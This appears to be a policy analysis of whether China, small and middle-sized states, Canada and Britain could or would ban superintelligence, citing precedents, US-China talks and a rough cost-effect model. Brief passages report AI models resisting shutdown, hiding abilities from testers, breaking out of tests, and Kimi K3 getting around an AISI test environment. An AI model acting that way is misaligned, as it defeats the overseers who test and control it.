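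The tutoring ban came closest to the popular picture of a ban imposed by administrative order. A reform commission that Xi chairs approved the policy, and the Party and State Council published it jointly. It forced companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit and barred them from raising money on the stock market or teaching on weekends and holidays. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed about 60,000 people. The official count of closures came from local authorities, who had reason to report success, but the collapse of the listed companies confirms that most of the reported closures were real.

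Demand for tutoring persisted because the university entrance exam was as competitive as before. Wealthier parents hired tutors to teach at home, some under the title of nanny, and the government set fines for illegal tutoring in 2023. By 2024 enforcement had loosened and New Oriental was opening centres again. Officials who can impose a ban in two months can also easily relax it without announcing the change.

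Bitcoin mining is a closer match for AI, since it also uses buildings full of specialised chips that consume a lot of electricity. Provinces cut off the mines within weeks of the warning in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where miners operate from their internet addresses, put China's share of the world total at 44% that month, zero in July and 22% in September. The most likely explanation for the rebound is that many miners kept operating and hid their location until they felt safe. Others shipped their machines abroad, and the United States soon had more than a third of the world total.

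A frontier training run would be harder to hide than a cryptocurrency mine, because developers can't easily split it among small, unconnected sites. But a Chinese company could rent chips abroad, so a ban would have to cover that too.

The gene-editing case began in November 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Ministry rules from 2003 already forbade this, but they carried no criminal penalty, and oversight was too weak to detect the experiment, for which He's team had forged the ethics approval. The government suspended the work within days, and a year later a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The new offence carries up to seven years.

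That history is the best guide to a superintelligence ban, because the banned act was research that a small group could keep secret. China already had a rule against it, which failed because officials learned of the violation from the man who committed it. They would find it easier to detect violations by AI laboratories that need large clusters, but a new training method that needed little computing power would be about as hard to detect as the earlier research.

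### Human control and "AI Plus"

Chinese regulators take seriously the possibility of losing control of AI. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence, The Straits Times reports. The latest edition, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), was published on 14 September and warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement. It raises doubts about whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of that process. It also describes models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of tests into real systems.

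ControlAI's briefers could use much of that text unchanged, but the framework's recommendations differ from ControlAI's. The framework asks regulators to be tolerant towards AI research and makes promoting innovation "the first priority". On catastrophic risks, it proposes only to study rules that everyone could agree on. It is also not binding. In an interview published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, describes it as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies.

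Xi gave the two aims in the same order at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He said first that countries should "seize this rare, historic opportunity" to innovate and share open-source technology, and then that laws, monitoring and emergency systems should "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also objected to countries stretching national security too far in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American chip controls.

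Xi's principle, like Burnham's guardrail on control, could support a ban, but Chinese officials have shown no sign of reading it that way. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers with that view will regulate AI and keep developing it rather than ban it.

China's economic plans depend on AI. "AI Plus" is a State Council programme to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Its targets, set in 2025, are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi valued the core industries of this "smart economy" at at least 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion.

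A ban that defined ASI only by its ability to overthrow the state would not necessarily conflict with AI Plus, and it might appeal to the Communist Party, whose first concern is staying in power. But a ban on precursors to ASI would restrict the agents that AI Plus is meant to spread. It would also affect companies such as Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025.

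China's preference for open models also complicates a ban. Developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI publish their weights, which helps them win users abroad, and Hugging Face used a Z.AI model to investigate the July break-in. In August, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of an AISI test environment. So China has the same control problem as the American laboratories, and it also cannot recall the models its developers have published.

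### Replies to American calls for restraint

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

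Guo was milder the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said China gave equal weight to development and security and wanted prompt safeguards to stop AI getting out of control. He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, which is nearly the same argument the British business secretary uses against acting first. Guo's position leaves room for a worldwide rule, preferably through the United Nations, but gives little support to a unilateral Chinese ban.

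Beijing has reason to suspect Amodei's appeal, which can look like a way to keep an American lead because Anthropic has asked Washington for tighter limits on the chips China can buy. The day before Guo first spoke, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chen might therefore welcome a limit on American models, but until there is one, he has a strong reason to want Chinese models that are just as good.

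### The scientists, and the missing AI law

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu. Both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao is well regarded by China's leadership, and Xi wrote him a public letter of praise in 2024.

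Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences made a related case to a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. He argued that today's methods of training models to follow human values would probably fail with a superintelligence, and that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent its reckless development. He thought it better to slow down than to risk an irreversible outcome (Jin, 2026, *Superintelligence development*). The English version came with a note that the views were not necessarily those of China Daily, another state newspaper. Editors at such papers don't print arguments the Party has forbidden, so a Chinese scientist can evidently call for slowing down, though this doesn't mean the leadership agrees.

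China has no general AI law, which would be the obvious place for a ban. The State Council listed a draft in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise to work on legislation for AI's healthy development. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has one article on AI, which mostly supports research. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. The leadership could still issue an order without a general law, but the lack of one suggests that it has been wary of strict general rules while the industry is growing.

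### Talks with Washington in 2026

China's most likely reason to adopt a ban would be an American promise to do the same. The two governments talked about AI more in 2026 than in any previous year. Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at their May summit in Beijing (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

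Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

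The United States and China use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House announced that both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" a dialogue on artificial intelligence. People's Daily Online's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Foreign Ministry as saying only that China respected the American choice of term. The dialogue is therefore about AI in general. A joint ban would need a definition, and the governments would first have to separate ASI from everything else Trump now calls "super intelligence".

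*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiong's article, from China's state news agency, doesn't mention this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The reported agreement resembles one Xi made with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons,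 which also had no way to verify compliance.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent praised the military pledge and defended keeping the American lead in the same interview. Neither government has proposed limiting what the other may develop. Their next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

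### Being able to ban, and having a reason to

China has the strongest powers to impose a ban of any country that hosts frontier laboratories, and its government is probably the only one that could do so before its companies had time to organise against it. At present, though, the leadership has more reason to oppose a ban. A unilateral ban would leave American companies free to continue and would hold back an industry that Xi wants to lead growth.

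That calculation could change if an AI system in China caused serious damage and resisted its operators. The government suspended He Jiankui's research within days, and it would probably act as fast against a system that threatened its authority. The calculation could also change if China and the United States agreed on a ban. China could issue its order the same week, while Trump would still need Congress to make the American ban permanent, so China might well enact the ban first.

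Other governments would then have to decide whether to trust the ban. A published order would show what China had forbidden, but not whether officials enforced it or whether it applied to the army. Outside measurements could also be wrong. After China banned cryptocurrency mining, the best outside measurement showed that mining had stopped completely during weeks when many miners were probably still working.

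AI leaves some better evidence. Satellites can spot a large new data centre, and analysts can estimate its power supply. Foreign laboratories can test Chinese models whose weights are public, as AISI did with Kimi K3, and a sharp jump in ability would suggest somebody had broken the ban. American officials can track sales of Nvidia chips, though this becomes less useful as China switches to its own chips. Unreleased models would be harder to check in China than elsewhere, because a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about one could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets.

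Inspections would be the only thorough check. China has accepted them before, admitting international inspectors to its chemical plants hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But AI companies guard their code and training records much more closely than chemical plants guard their tanks, and Beijing would be unlikely to admit American inspectors to its laboratories unless Chinese inspectors could visit OpenAI and Anthropic. The new dialogue could start smaller. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and if they used the same tests, each could at least interpret the other's results.

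## Small and middle-sized states with little frontier industry

China and the United States could each stop a real project, but both governments have strong reasons not to. A country without a frontier laboratory has no such project to stop and little reason to avoid a ban. Vanuatu's parliament has one chamber of 52 members. If most of them wanted to forbid developing ASI on the islands, no local company would lose a product and no industry would lobby against the bill. People could still use American and Chinese chatbots.

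Such a law would have no direct effect at first, since nobody is trying to build ASI in Vanuatu. It might matter later, if a larger country passed a ban and a company looked for somewhere with cheap power and no rules, but few small islands could power a large data centre. The law would mainly serve as an example to other countries, and small states have tried to set such examples before.

### Five precedents

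In July 1979 voters in Palau, a group of Pacific islands that the United States then administered, approved the world's first nuclear-free constitution. It banned nuclear weapons, power plants and waste unless three quarters of voters agreed otherwise. The United States wanted free access for its warships and wrote that into the agreement that would give Palau independence and aid. Palauans voted on the agreement seven times between 1983 and 1990, and each time a majority approved it but fell short of three quarters. In 1992 they amended the constitution so that a simple majority was enough, and Palau became independent in October 1994. American ships may now carry nuclear weapons into Palau without saying so, though the United States promised not to store or test them there. It made similar promises to its other Pacific partners, so the constitution probably delayed the agreement more than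 it changed its terms.

New Zealand kept nuclear-armed ships out despite American pressure. In early 1985 David Lange's Labour government refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States suspended its defence guarantee to New Zealand in August 1986. In June 1987 the New Zealand parliament passed a law that bars nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships and makes possessing a nuclear weapon punishable by up to ten years in prison. The United States imposed no trade sanctions, but no American warship visited again until November 2016. By then the Navy had long since removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships, for reasons unrelated to New Zealand.

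The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest precedent for a small state's superintelligence ban, because its members renounced weapons they didn't have. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it. Guyana, Thailand and the Holy See ratified it on the day it opened for signature that September, and it took effect in January 2021 after the fiftieth ratification. More than 70 countries have now joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has, and China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2017.

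Costa Rica's campaign at the UN for a ban on human cloning failed because it asked for too much. In 2001, France and Germany had proposed a treaty against cloning babies, a practice hardly any government wanted to defend. Costa Rica, with American support, wanted to forbid cloning embryos for research as well. Countries that allowed such research, including Britain, refused, and in November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which 84 countries supported and 34 opposed. There is still no worldwide treaty against cloning babies. A small state that campaigned for a superintelligence ban covering a long list of precursors could lose the narrower agreement in the same way.

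Vanuatu had more success by going to court. It took up a proposal from law students at the University of the South Pacific to ask the International Court of Justice what governments owe one another on climate change. In March 2023 the General Assembly sent the question to the Court without a vote. In July 2025 the judges answered unanimously that states have a legal duty to protect the climate and may owe reparations if they breach it. Lawyers can now cite that opinion in national courts, but it isn't binding, and it has had no visible effect on the largest polluters. The United States went ahead with its planned withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement six months later.

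Of the five laws, only New Zealand's clearly changed what a powerful state did, and the change was limited to New Zealand's own harbours. The law worked because the US Navy wanted to use those harbours. Palau also had ports the Navy wanted, but it needed American aid and eventually gave in. A country that hopes to influence the AI powers with a ban would therefore need to control something their companies want and not depend on those powers for help.

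### Who has asked for a ban

No small or middle-sized country is known to have a bill to ban superintelligence before its parliament. Canada has come closest. In June 2026, a cross-party group of its MPs and senators backed an international ban after ControlAI began using the methods in Ottawa that it had used in Britain. In a statement, they called for Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI.

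AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists nine MPs and seven senators as signatories. The MPs include four Conservatives and three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, who are all former cabinet ministers. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec nationalist party, which brings the total to about 30 of the 343 MPs. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian parliamentarians in just over nine months, so roughly one in eight signed in their own name. The early rate in Britain was about one in three, but for a milder text.

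The signatories did not ask for a Canadian law, but ControlAI had, telling a House of Commons committee that Canada should prevent the development of ASI on its own soil. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), a witness at a hearing on 26 January accepted that domestic action alone could not protect Canadians but thought it would strengthen Canada's position in negotiations. The committee also heard that China might sign an agreement once a crisis had hit.

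Ottawa has the legal power to pass a ban. Criminal law is federal in Canada, and in 2004 Parliament made human cloning a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The government has shown no interest in using that power on AI. When an MP asked the AI minister, Evan Solomon, about working with other countries so that Canada would not fall behind in the race for ASI, he pointed to $50 million for the AI safety institute (transcript on openparliament.ca). In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone. Solomon replied that regulatory and technical solutions exist (CP24, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). The government's main AI bill, C-34, would give companies that run chatbots a duty to act responsibly (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step'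 on regulation*, 2026). In November Canada joined the Paris Call, which describes "building" safe advanced AI as a common responsibility (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

Heads of government elsewhere have taken positions about as strong as Burnham's. On 21 September, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It has 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories include several EU leaders and the leaders of Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. They say that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and ask for compulsory testing before release. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could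 set standards, help verify compliance, and convene states when a model crosses an agreed threshold. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

The text would not forbid ASI, and some of its signatories want to build more capable AI themselves. In April, Canada and Finland had agreed to expand their compute and explore working together on frontier models, according to AI Governance Tracker. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, welcomed the leaders' appeals but went further in *Statement* (2026), asking every country to license developers, halt recursive self-improvement and shut companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. A small state could shut a company out immediately, but its own people would lose the products and the company would hardly be affected.

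New Zealand, the Holy See and all the Pacific island and Caribbean states were missing from the original list of signatories. New Zealand's recent bill in this field would keep under-16s off social media and AI companion services, according to JURIST's *New Zealand PM introduces under-16 social media and AI companion ban*. Its parliament would still be a good place to start a ban, because it has a single chamber and no court can strike down its laws. Parliament normally chooses members' bills by ballot, but a bill skips the ballot if 61 members outside the government support it.

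The Holy See could enact a ban faster than any other government, because the pope holds full legislative power in Vatican City. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in his peace message for January 2024, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advised him on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. No pope has proposed a Vatican law against superintelligence. Such a law would cover only a few hundred residents, but Catholic politicians in much larger countries might pay attention to it.

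Caribbean governments have concentrated on weapons. In 2023 the Caribbean Community called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Ministers repeated that demand at a New York forum in September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments have discussed the subject since 2014 under a UN weapons convention that works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty.

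Campaigners have so far concentrated on countries where success would matter more. If they only wanted a first ban somewhere, a Pacific parliament would take much less work to persuade. ControlAI has given enough briefings in Canada to have briefed every member of Vanuatu's parliament twice.

### What these countries control

A few middle-sized states hold things that AI developers need.

| What they control | Who has it | What weakens it |
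|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites | Norway, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia | Developers can rent or build elsewhere |
| Chip-making machines and chemicals | The Netherlands, Japan | ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can restrict them too |
| Advanced chips and their memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Both rely on the United States for defence |
| Minerals | Democratic Republic of the Congo (cobalt, tantalum) | Chips need small amounts, which buyers can stockpile |
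| Votes at the UN | The Forum of Small States, with 108 of the 193 members | General Assembly resolutions don't bind |

Data-centre sites are the closest equivalent to New Zealand's harbours. In July 2025 OpenAI and two partners announced a site near Narvik, in northern Norway, with plans for 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, together they could perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, so a Norwegian ban would cover a site where a company could attempt a large training run. Norway also plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). However, its government has not proposed a ban, and a company could move the run to a data centre in Texas.

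Minerals give a state less power over AI than they seem to. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo suspended cobalt exports in 2025, the price more than doubled by the end of the year, but batteries use far more cobalt than chips do. Governments that own such resources mostly want to profit from AI. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists minerals, energy and chip manufacturing as the "physical backbone" of AI and treats them as a reason to cooperate on growth.

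Small and middle-sized states could use their votes in the UN General Assembly as Vanuatu did on climate change. A majority could ask the International Court of Justice whether a state breaches its duties to others by letting its companies build an uncontrollable AI. The court's opinion would take years and would not be binding, but the request would not need American or Chinese approval.

### Acting together

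Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together or the great powers will decide for them. Campaigners apply the same reasoning to ASI. They argue that a middle-sized country that does nothing must ally with a superpower and hope that the superpower still respects its independence after building ASI, and that the alliance gives it no say over whether the system stays under control. They conclude that most such countries would do better to deter everyone, including their allies, from building ASI.

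It is doubtful how much these states could achieve without the superpowers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a ban can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But American companies design most of the chips and run most of the cloud services. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the United States and China in charge, though states with particular leverage may join the governing council later. It keeps the number of parties small so that they can respond quickly.

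*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood the danger would sign a ban out of fear for their own lives, and that those who refused would face an alliance prepared to use force, including the United States, China and Russia. Canada, Norway and Singapore could not threaten force in that way.

These states also depend on the countries they would be pressing. Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June, and it could offer each member of a coalition better access if it left. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for members that leave, but a government that has just lost the AI its hospitals and banks use may prefer to accept the penalty. The Nordic and Baltic ministers have warned about relying on too few providers.

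Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives middle powers the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, possibly leaving the United States with 99% of the world's economic output, so it advises middle powers to help the Americans beat China and bargain for a share in return. Both camps expect middle powers to lose most of their influence if they do nothing, but they disagree about whether anyone could control superintelligence. A share would be worthless if the Americans couldn't control it. If they could, the share would be very valuable, and a country that had used up its influence on a failed ban would regret it.

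The campaign against landmines is the best precedent for a coalition of this kind. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to sign a treaty within about a year. The talks took place outside the UN forum where the large powers could have blocked a treaty, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, though the United States made no new anti-personnel mines for more than two decades. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

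A similar treaty on ASI could be written to take effect only after, say, thirty countries had ratified it, so that no member had to face Washington alone. Each country would still have to decide whether to wait for the treaty to take effect or pass its own law at once, as Belgium did.

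## What a first ban would cost and what it would change

The countries where a ban would stop the most ASI development also have the most to lose from a ban, while those that would lose the least host little of that development. A rough calculation shows how large the difference is and which assumptions matter most in the argument about being the first to ban ASI.

### A rough calculation

The direct effect of a ban is the share of the world's frontier AI development that it stops. It depends on three things, which multiply because a ban achieves nothing if any one of them is zero:

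*Direct effect = share of world frontier development in the country × chance that the state enforces the ban × share of the work that does not relocate*

A ban can also work through other governments:

*Indirect effect = chance that another country follows because of the ban × that country's direct effect*

A US ban counts as an effect of an earlier British law only if Congress would not have passed it anyway. Every input below is an illustrative guess.

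| | Share of development | Enforced | Does not relocate | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | Not counted | 0.45 |
| United Kingdom | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 5% of 0.45 = 0.022 | 0.046 |
| Small state | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0.5% of 0.45 = 0.002 | 0.002 |

On these numbers, an American ban would stop about ten times as much development as a British one and 200 times as much as a small state's. Most of the gap between the United States and Britain comes from the larger American share of development, and the rest from how easily the work could move abroad. If Britain passed a ban, Alphabet could move much of Google DeepMind's work to its own engineers in California. An American laboratory would struggle to find another country with enough chips, power and researchers, so the table assumes that most of its work would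 stop rather than move.

The enforcement value is 0.8 for both countries, so it doesn't affect the comparison. That is probably too high for the United States, where a president can decline to enforce a law, as Donald Trump did with the TikTok ban. Halving the American value to 0.4 would cut the American effect to 0.22, still more than six times the British total.

Published estimates give a partial check on the shares. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had found, and China about 15%. Using 0.75 instead of 0.7 for the American share raises the American effect only from 0.45 to 0.48. But Epoch AI counted chips by location, and a laboratory can direct a training run from another continent. Britain hosts far less than a tenth of the world's AI chips, so its share of 0.1 makes sense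 only as a measure of work that people in London lead. With a share of 0.01, Britain's direct effect would be 0.0024, about the same as the small state's total.

### The guess that matters most

The next table changes one British guess at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Guess | Low value | Total effect | High value | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of development | 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.15 | 0.058 |
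| Chance of enforcement | 0.4 | 0.034 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Work that does not relocate | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.6 | 0.070 |
| Chance that the US follows | 0.5% | 0.026 | 20% | 0.11 |

The chance that the United States follows matters most, and for a small state the whole case for a ban depends on it. It is also the hardest estimate to check, because no country has ever banned ASI. A campaigner who puts it at 20% and a minister who puts it at 0.5% can agree about everything else and still disagree fourfold about what a British ban would achieve.

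The formula leaves out some things that would affect the result, including the way bans reinforce each other. Work that would move from London to California has no obvious destination once California's laboratories have to stop too. If an American ban raised the share of British work that does not relocate from 0.3 to 0.8, Britain's direct effect would rise from 0.024 to 0.064. Adding up the effects of separate bans therefore understates the effect of a joint ban.

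The 45% figure is also a share of the world's development work, not of the risk. If one remaining laboratory can build ASI, stopping that work may only delay it. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December that the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a time lag, from China. An American ban that China ignored might delay ASI by little more than that lag. Campaigners could still think the delay worthwhile if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems.

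Finally, the calculation assumes that the ban covers current work. A ban that defined ASI only by its ability to overpower a state would stop almost no current work in any country.

### Would Britain lose the newest models?

Reynolds's main argument against a national law, which he made to the BBC, is that it would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he also argued Britain needs those models to deal with the risks of AI. Losing them could therefore leave the country more exposed to those risks.

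Some evidence supports the security half of this argument. Smith reports that in October somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites. Defenders who can't use the newest tools will find such flaws later than attackers who can. Constantin also reports that AISI found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test within five hours.

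The economic half can be estimated very roughly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. The top of that range is worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. If a ban left Britain a full year behind in everything AI could do for its economy, output would be up to £38 billion a year lower for as long as the lag lasted. If the chance of that were one in ten, the expected cost would be up to £3.8 billion a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because firms that can't get the newest model can keep using last year's.

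Liam Byrne, who chairs that committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee adds that businesses and the public will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, and that this summer's incidents have damaged that trust. On that view, wider adoption would offset the cost of some regulation. Byrne has said more bluntly that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". The committee made its own statement of the case when it opened its inquiry in October.

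Both men were mainly arguing about compulsory testing before release, which burdens foreign companies that want British customers. A ban on developing ASI in Britain would not burden a company that only sells there. OpenAI could keep selling the same chatbot on the same terms, so it would have less reason to withhold it than under the testing duties that Byrne's committee wants. Alphabet is the exception, because the ban would apply to its London laboratory. A ban that covered precursors would also be riskier, because a company whose model hacks well might hesitate to deploy it through British staff.

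Reynolds has a different objection to a law that burdens nobody. In his view, a country that writes rules but has no AI companies to apply them to is as badly off as one with plenty of companies and no rules. Britain has one such company, DeepMind, but a British ban would leave most of the industry untouched. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports Reynolds's view that solving the problem is not as easy as passing a law.

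### What the delayed releases show

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often regulation has kept models out of Europe. GovAI's researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each release in the United States with its release in the EU and Britain, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

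The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41 models) and 7% in Britain (about 26). Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build on the model from the first day. Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

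GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets to regulation. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) highlights the finding that the EU's AI Act had not clearly delayed anything. That finding is weaker than it sounds because the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the period GovAI studied.

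Smith cites the 7% as evidence that regulation already limits Britain's access. The figure supports the claim that regulation can delay products, but a typical delay did not involve the best model available. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to harsher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to AI. If that is right, companies hold products back partly because they can't tell what a law forbids, so a ban with a clear, narrow definition would cause fewer of these delays than one with a long list of precursors.

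The study offers no direct evidence about a ban, since all 375 releases took place under ordinary regulation. It also doesn't measure how a foreign government might retaliate, which is the larger worry. No British law prompted the American restrictions of 2026. A peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, predicted in June that "it will happen again", according to Westminster Brief. In House of Commons evidence from July, a committee chair told the AI minister that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. GovAI itself suggests that American concerns about national security may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

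This evidence supports both sides. Britain can lose access without passing any law, so refusing to legislate is a poor way to protect that access. But Washington has shown it is willing to cut off an ally, and a ban that angered the White House would give it another reason to do so. Reynolds's fear is reasonable, though nobody can say how likely the loss is, because it depends on how an American administration would interpret a British law. A ban that left American products alone would be easier to defend in Washington.

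### Do other countries follow?

Campaigners often cite the 14-day limit on embryo research as proof that a country can lead by going first. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Hunt did so in January's debate on a moratorium, repeating a fellow peer's claim that Mary Warnock's committee had helped set a global standard.

The 14-day limit did spread, and by 2016 at least a dozen countries had written it into law, including Canada, Sweden and Australia. But Britain's part was smaller than Hunt's account suggests. An American government ethics board had proposed 14 days in 1979, five years before Warnock's committee reported, and Spain passed the limit into law in 1988, two years before Britain. Some countries chose a different rule. Germany, for example, forbade destructive research on embryos. In the United States, Congress has never set a 14-day limit for all embryo research.

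The 14-day limit on embryo research was also easy to obey, because for decades no scientist could keep a human embryo alive outside the womb for anywhere near that long. Two teams came close in 2016 and stopped because of the limit. Pressure to relax it soon grew. The main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket prohibition in 2021, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed doubling the limit to 28 days. A ban on ASI alone would be similarly easy to obey if governments passed it before anyone could build ASI. An AI power that copied a ban on precursors would have to give something up from the first day.

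EU law offers a second test. The EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, and Brazil passed a law modelled on it the same year. More than 100 countries now have data protection laws, many of which borrow from European ones. They had practical reasons to borrow, because companies have to adapt their products to sell in the EU, and the EU restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it poorly.

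A British ban on developing ASI would have no such influence abroad, since foreign companies could ignore it without losing customers. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), points out that Britain has neither the EU's power to shape markets nor the influence of the United States over the industry. Britain could put pressure on foreign companies by barring them from selling in the country while they pursued ASI anywhere, but it could then lose access to the newest models.

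The United States, the country that matters most here, has not followed even the EU's lead on regulation. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024, a few months after the EU's AI Act came into force. But the US federal government has opposed attempts by states to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Congress hasn't passed a general data protection law either, although California has one.

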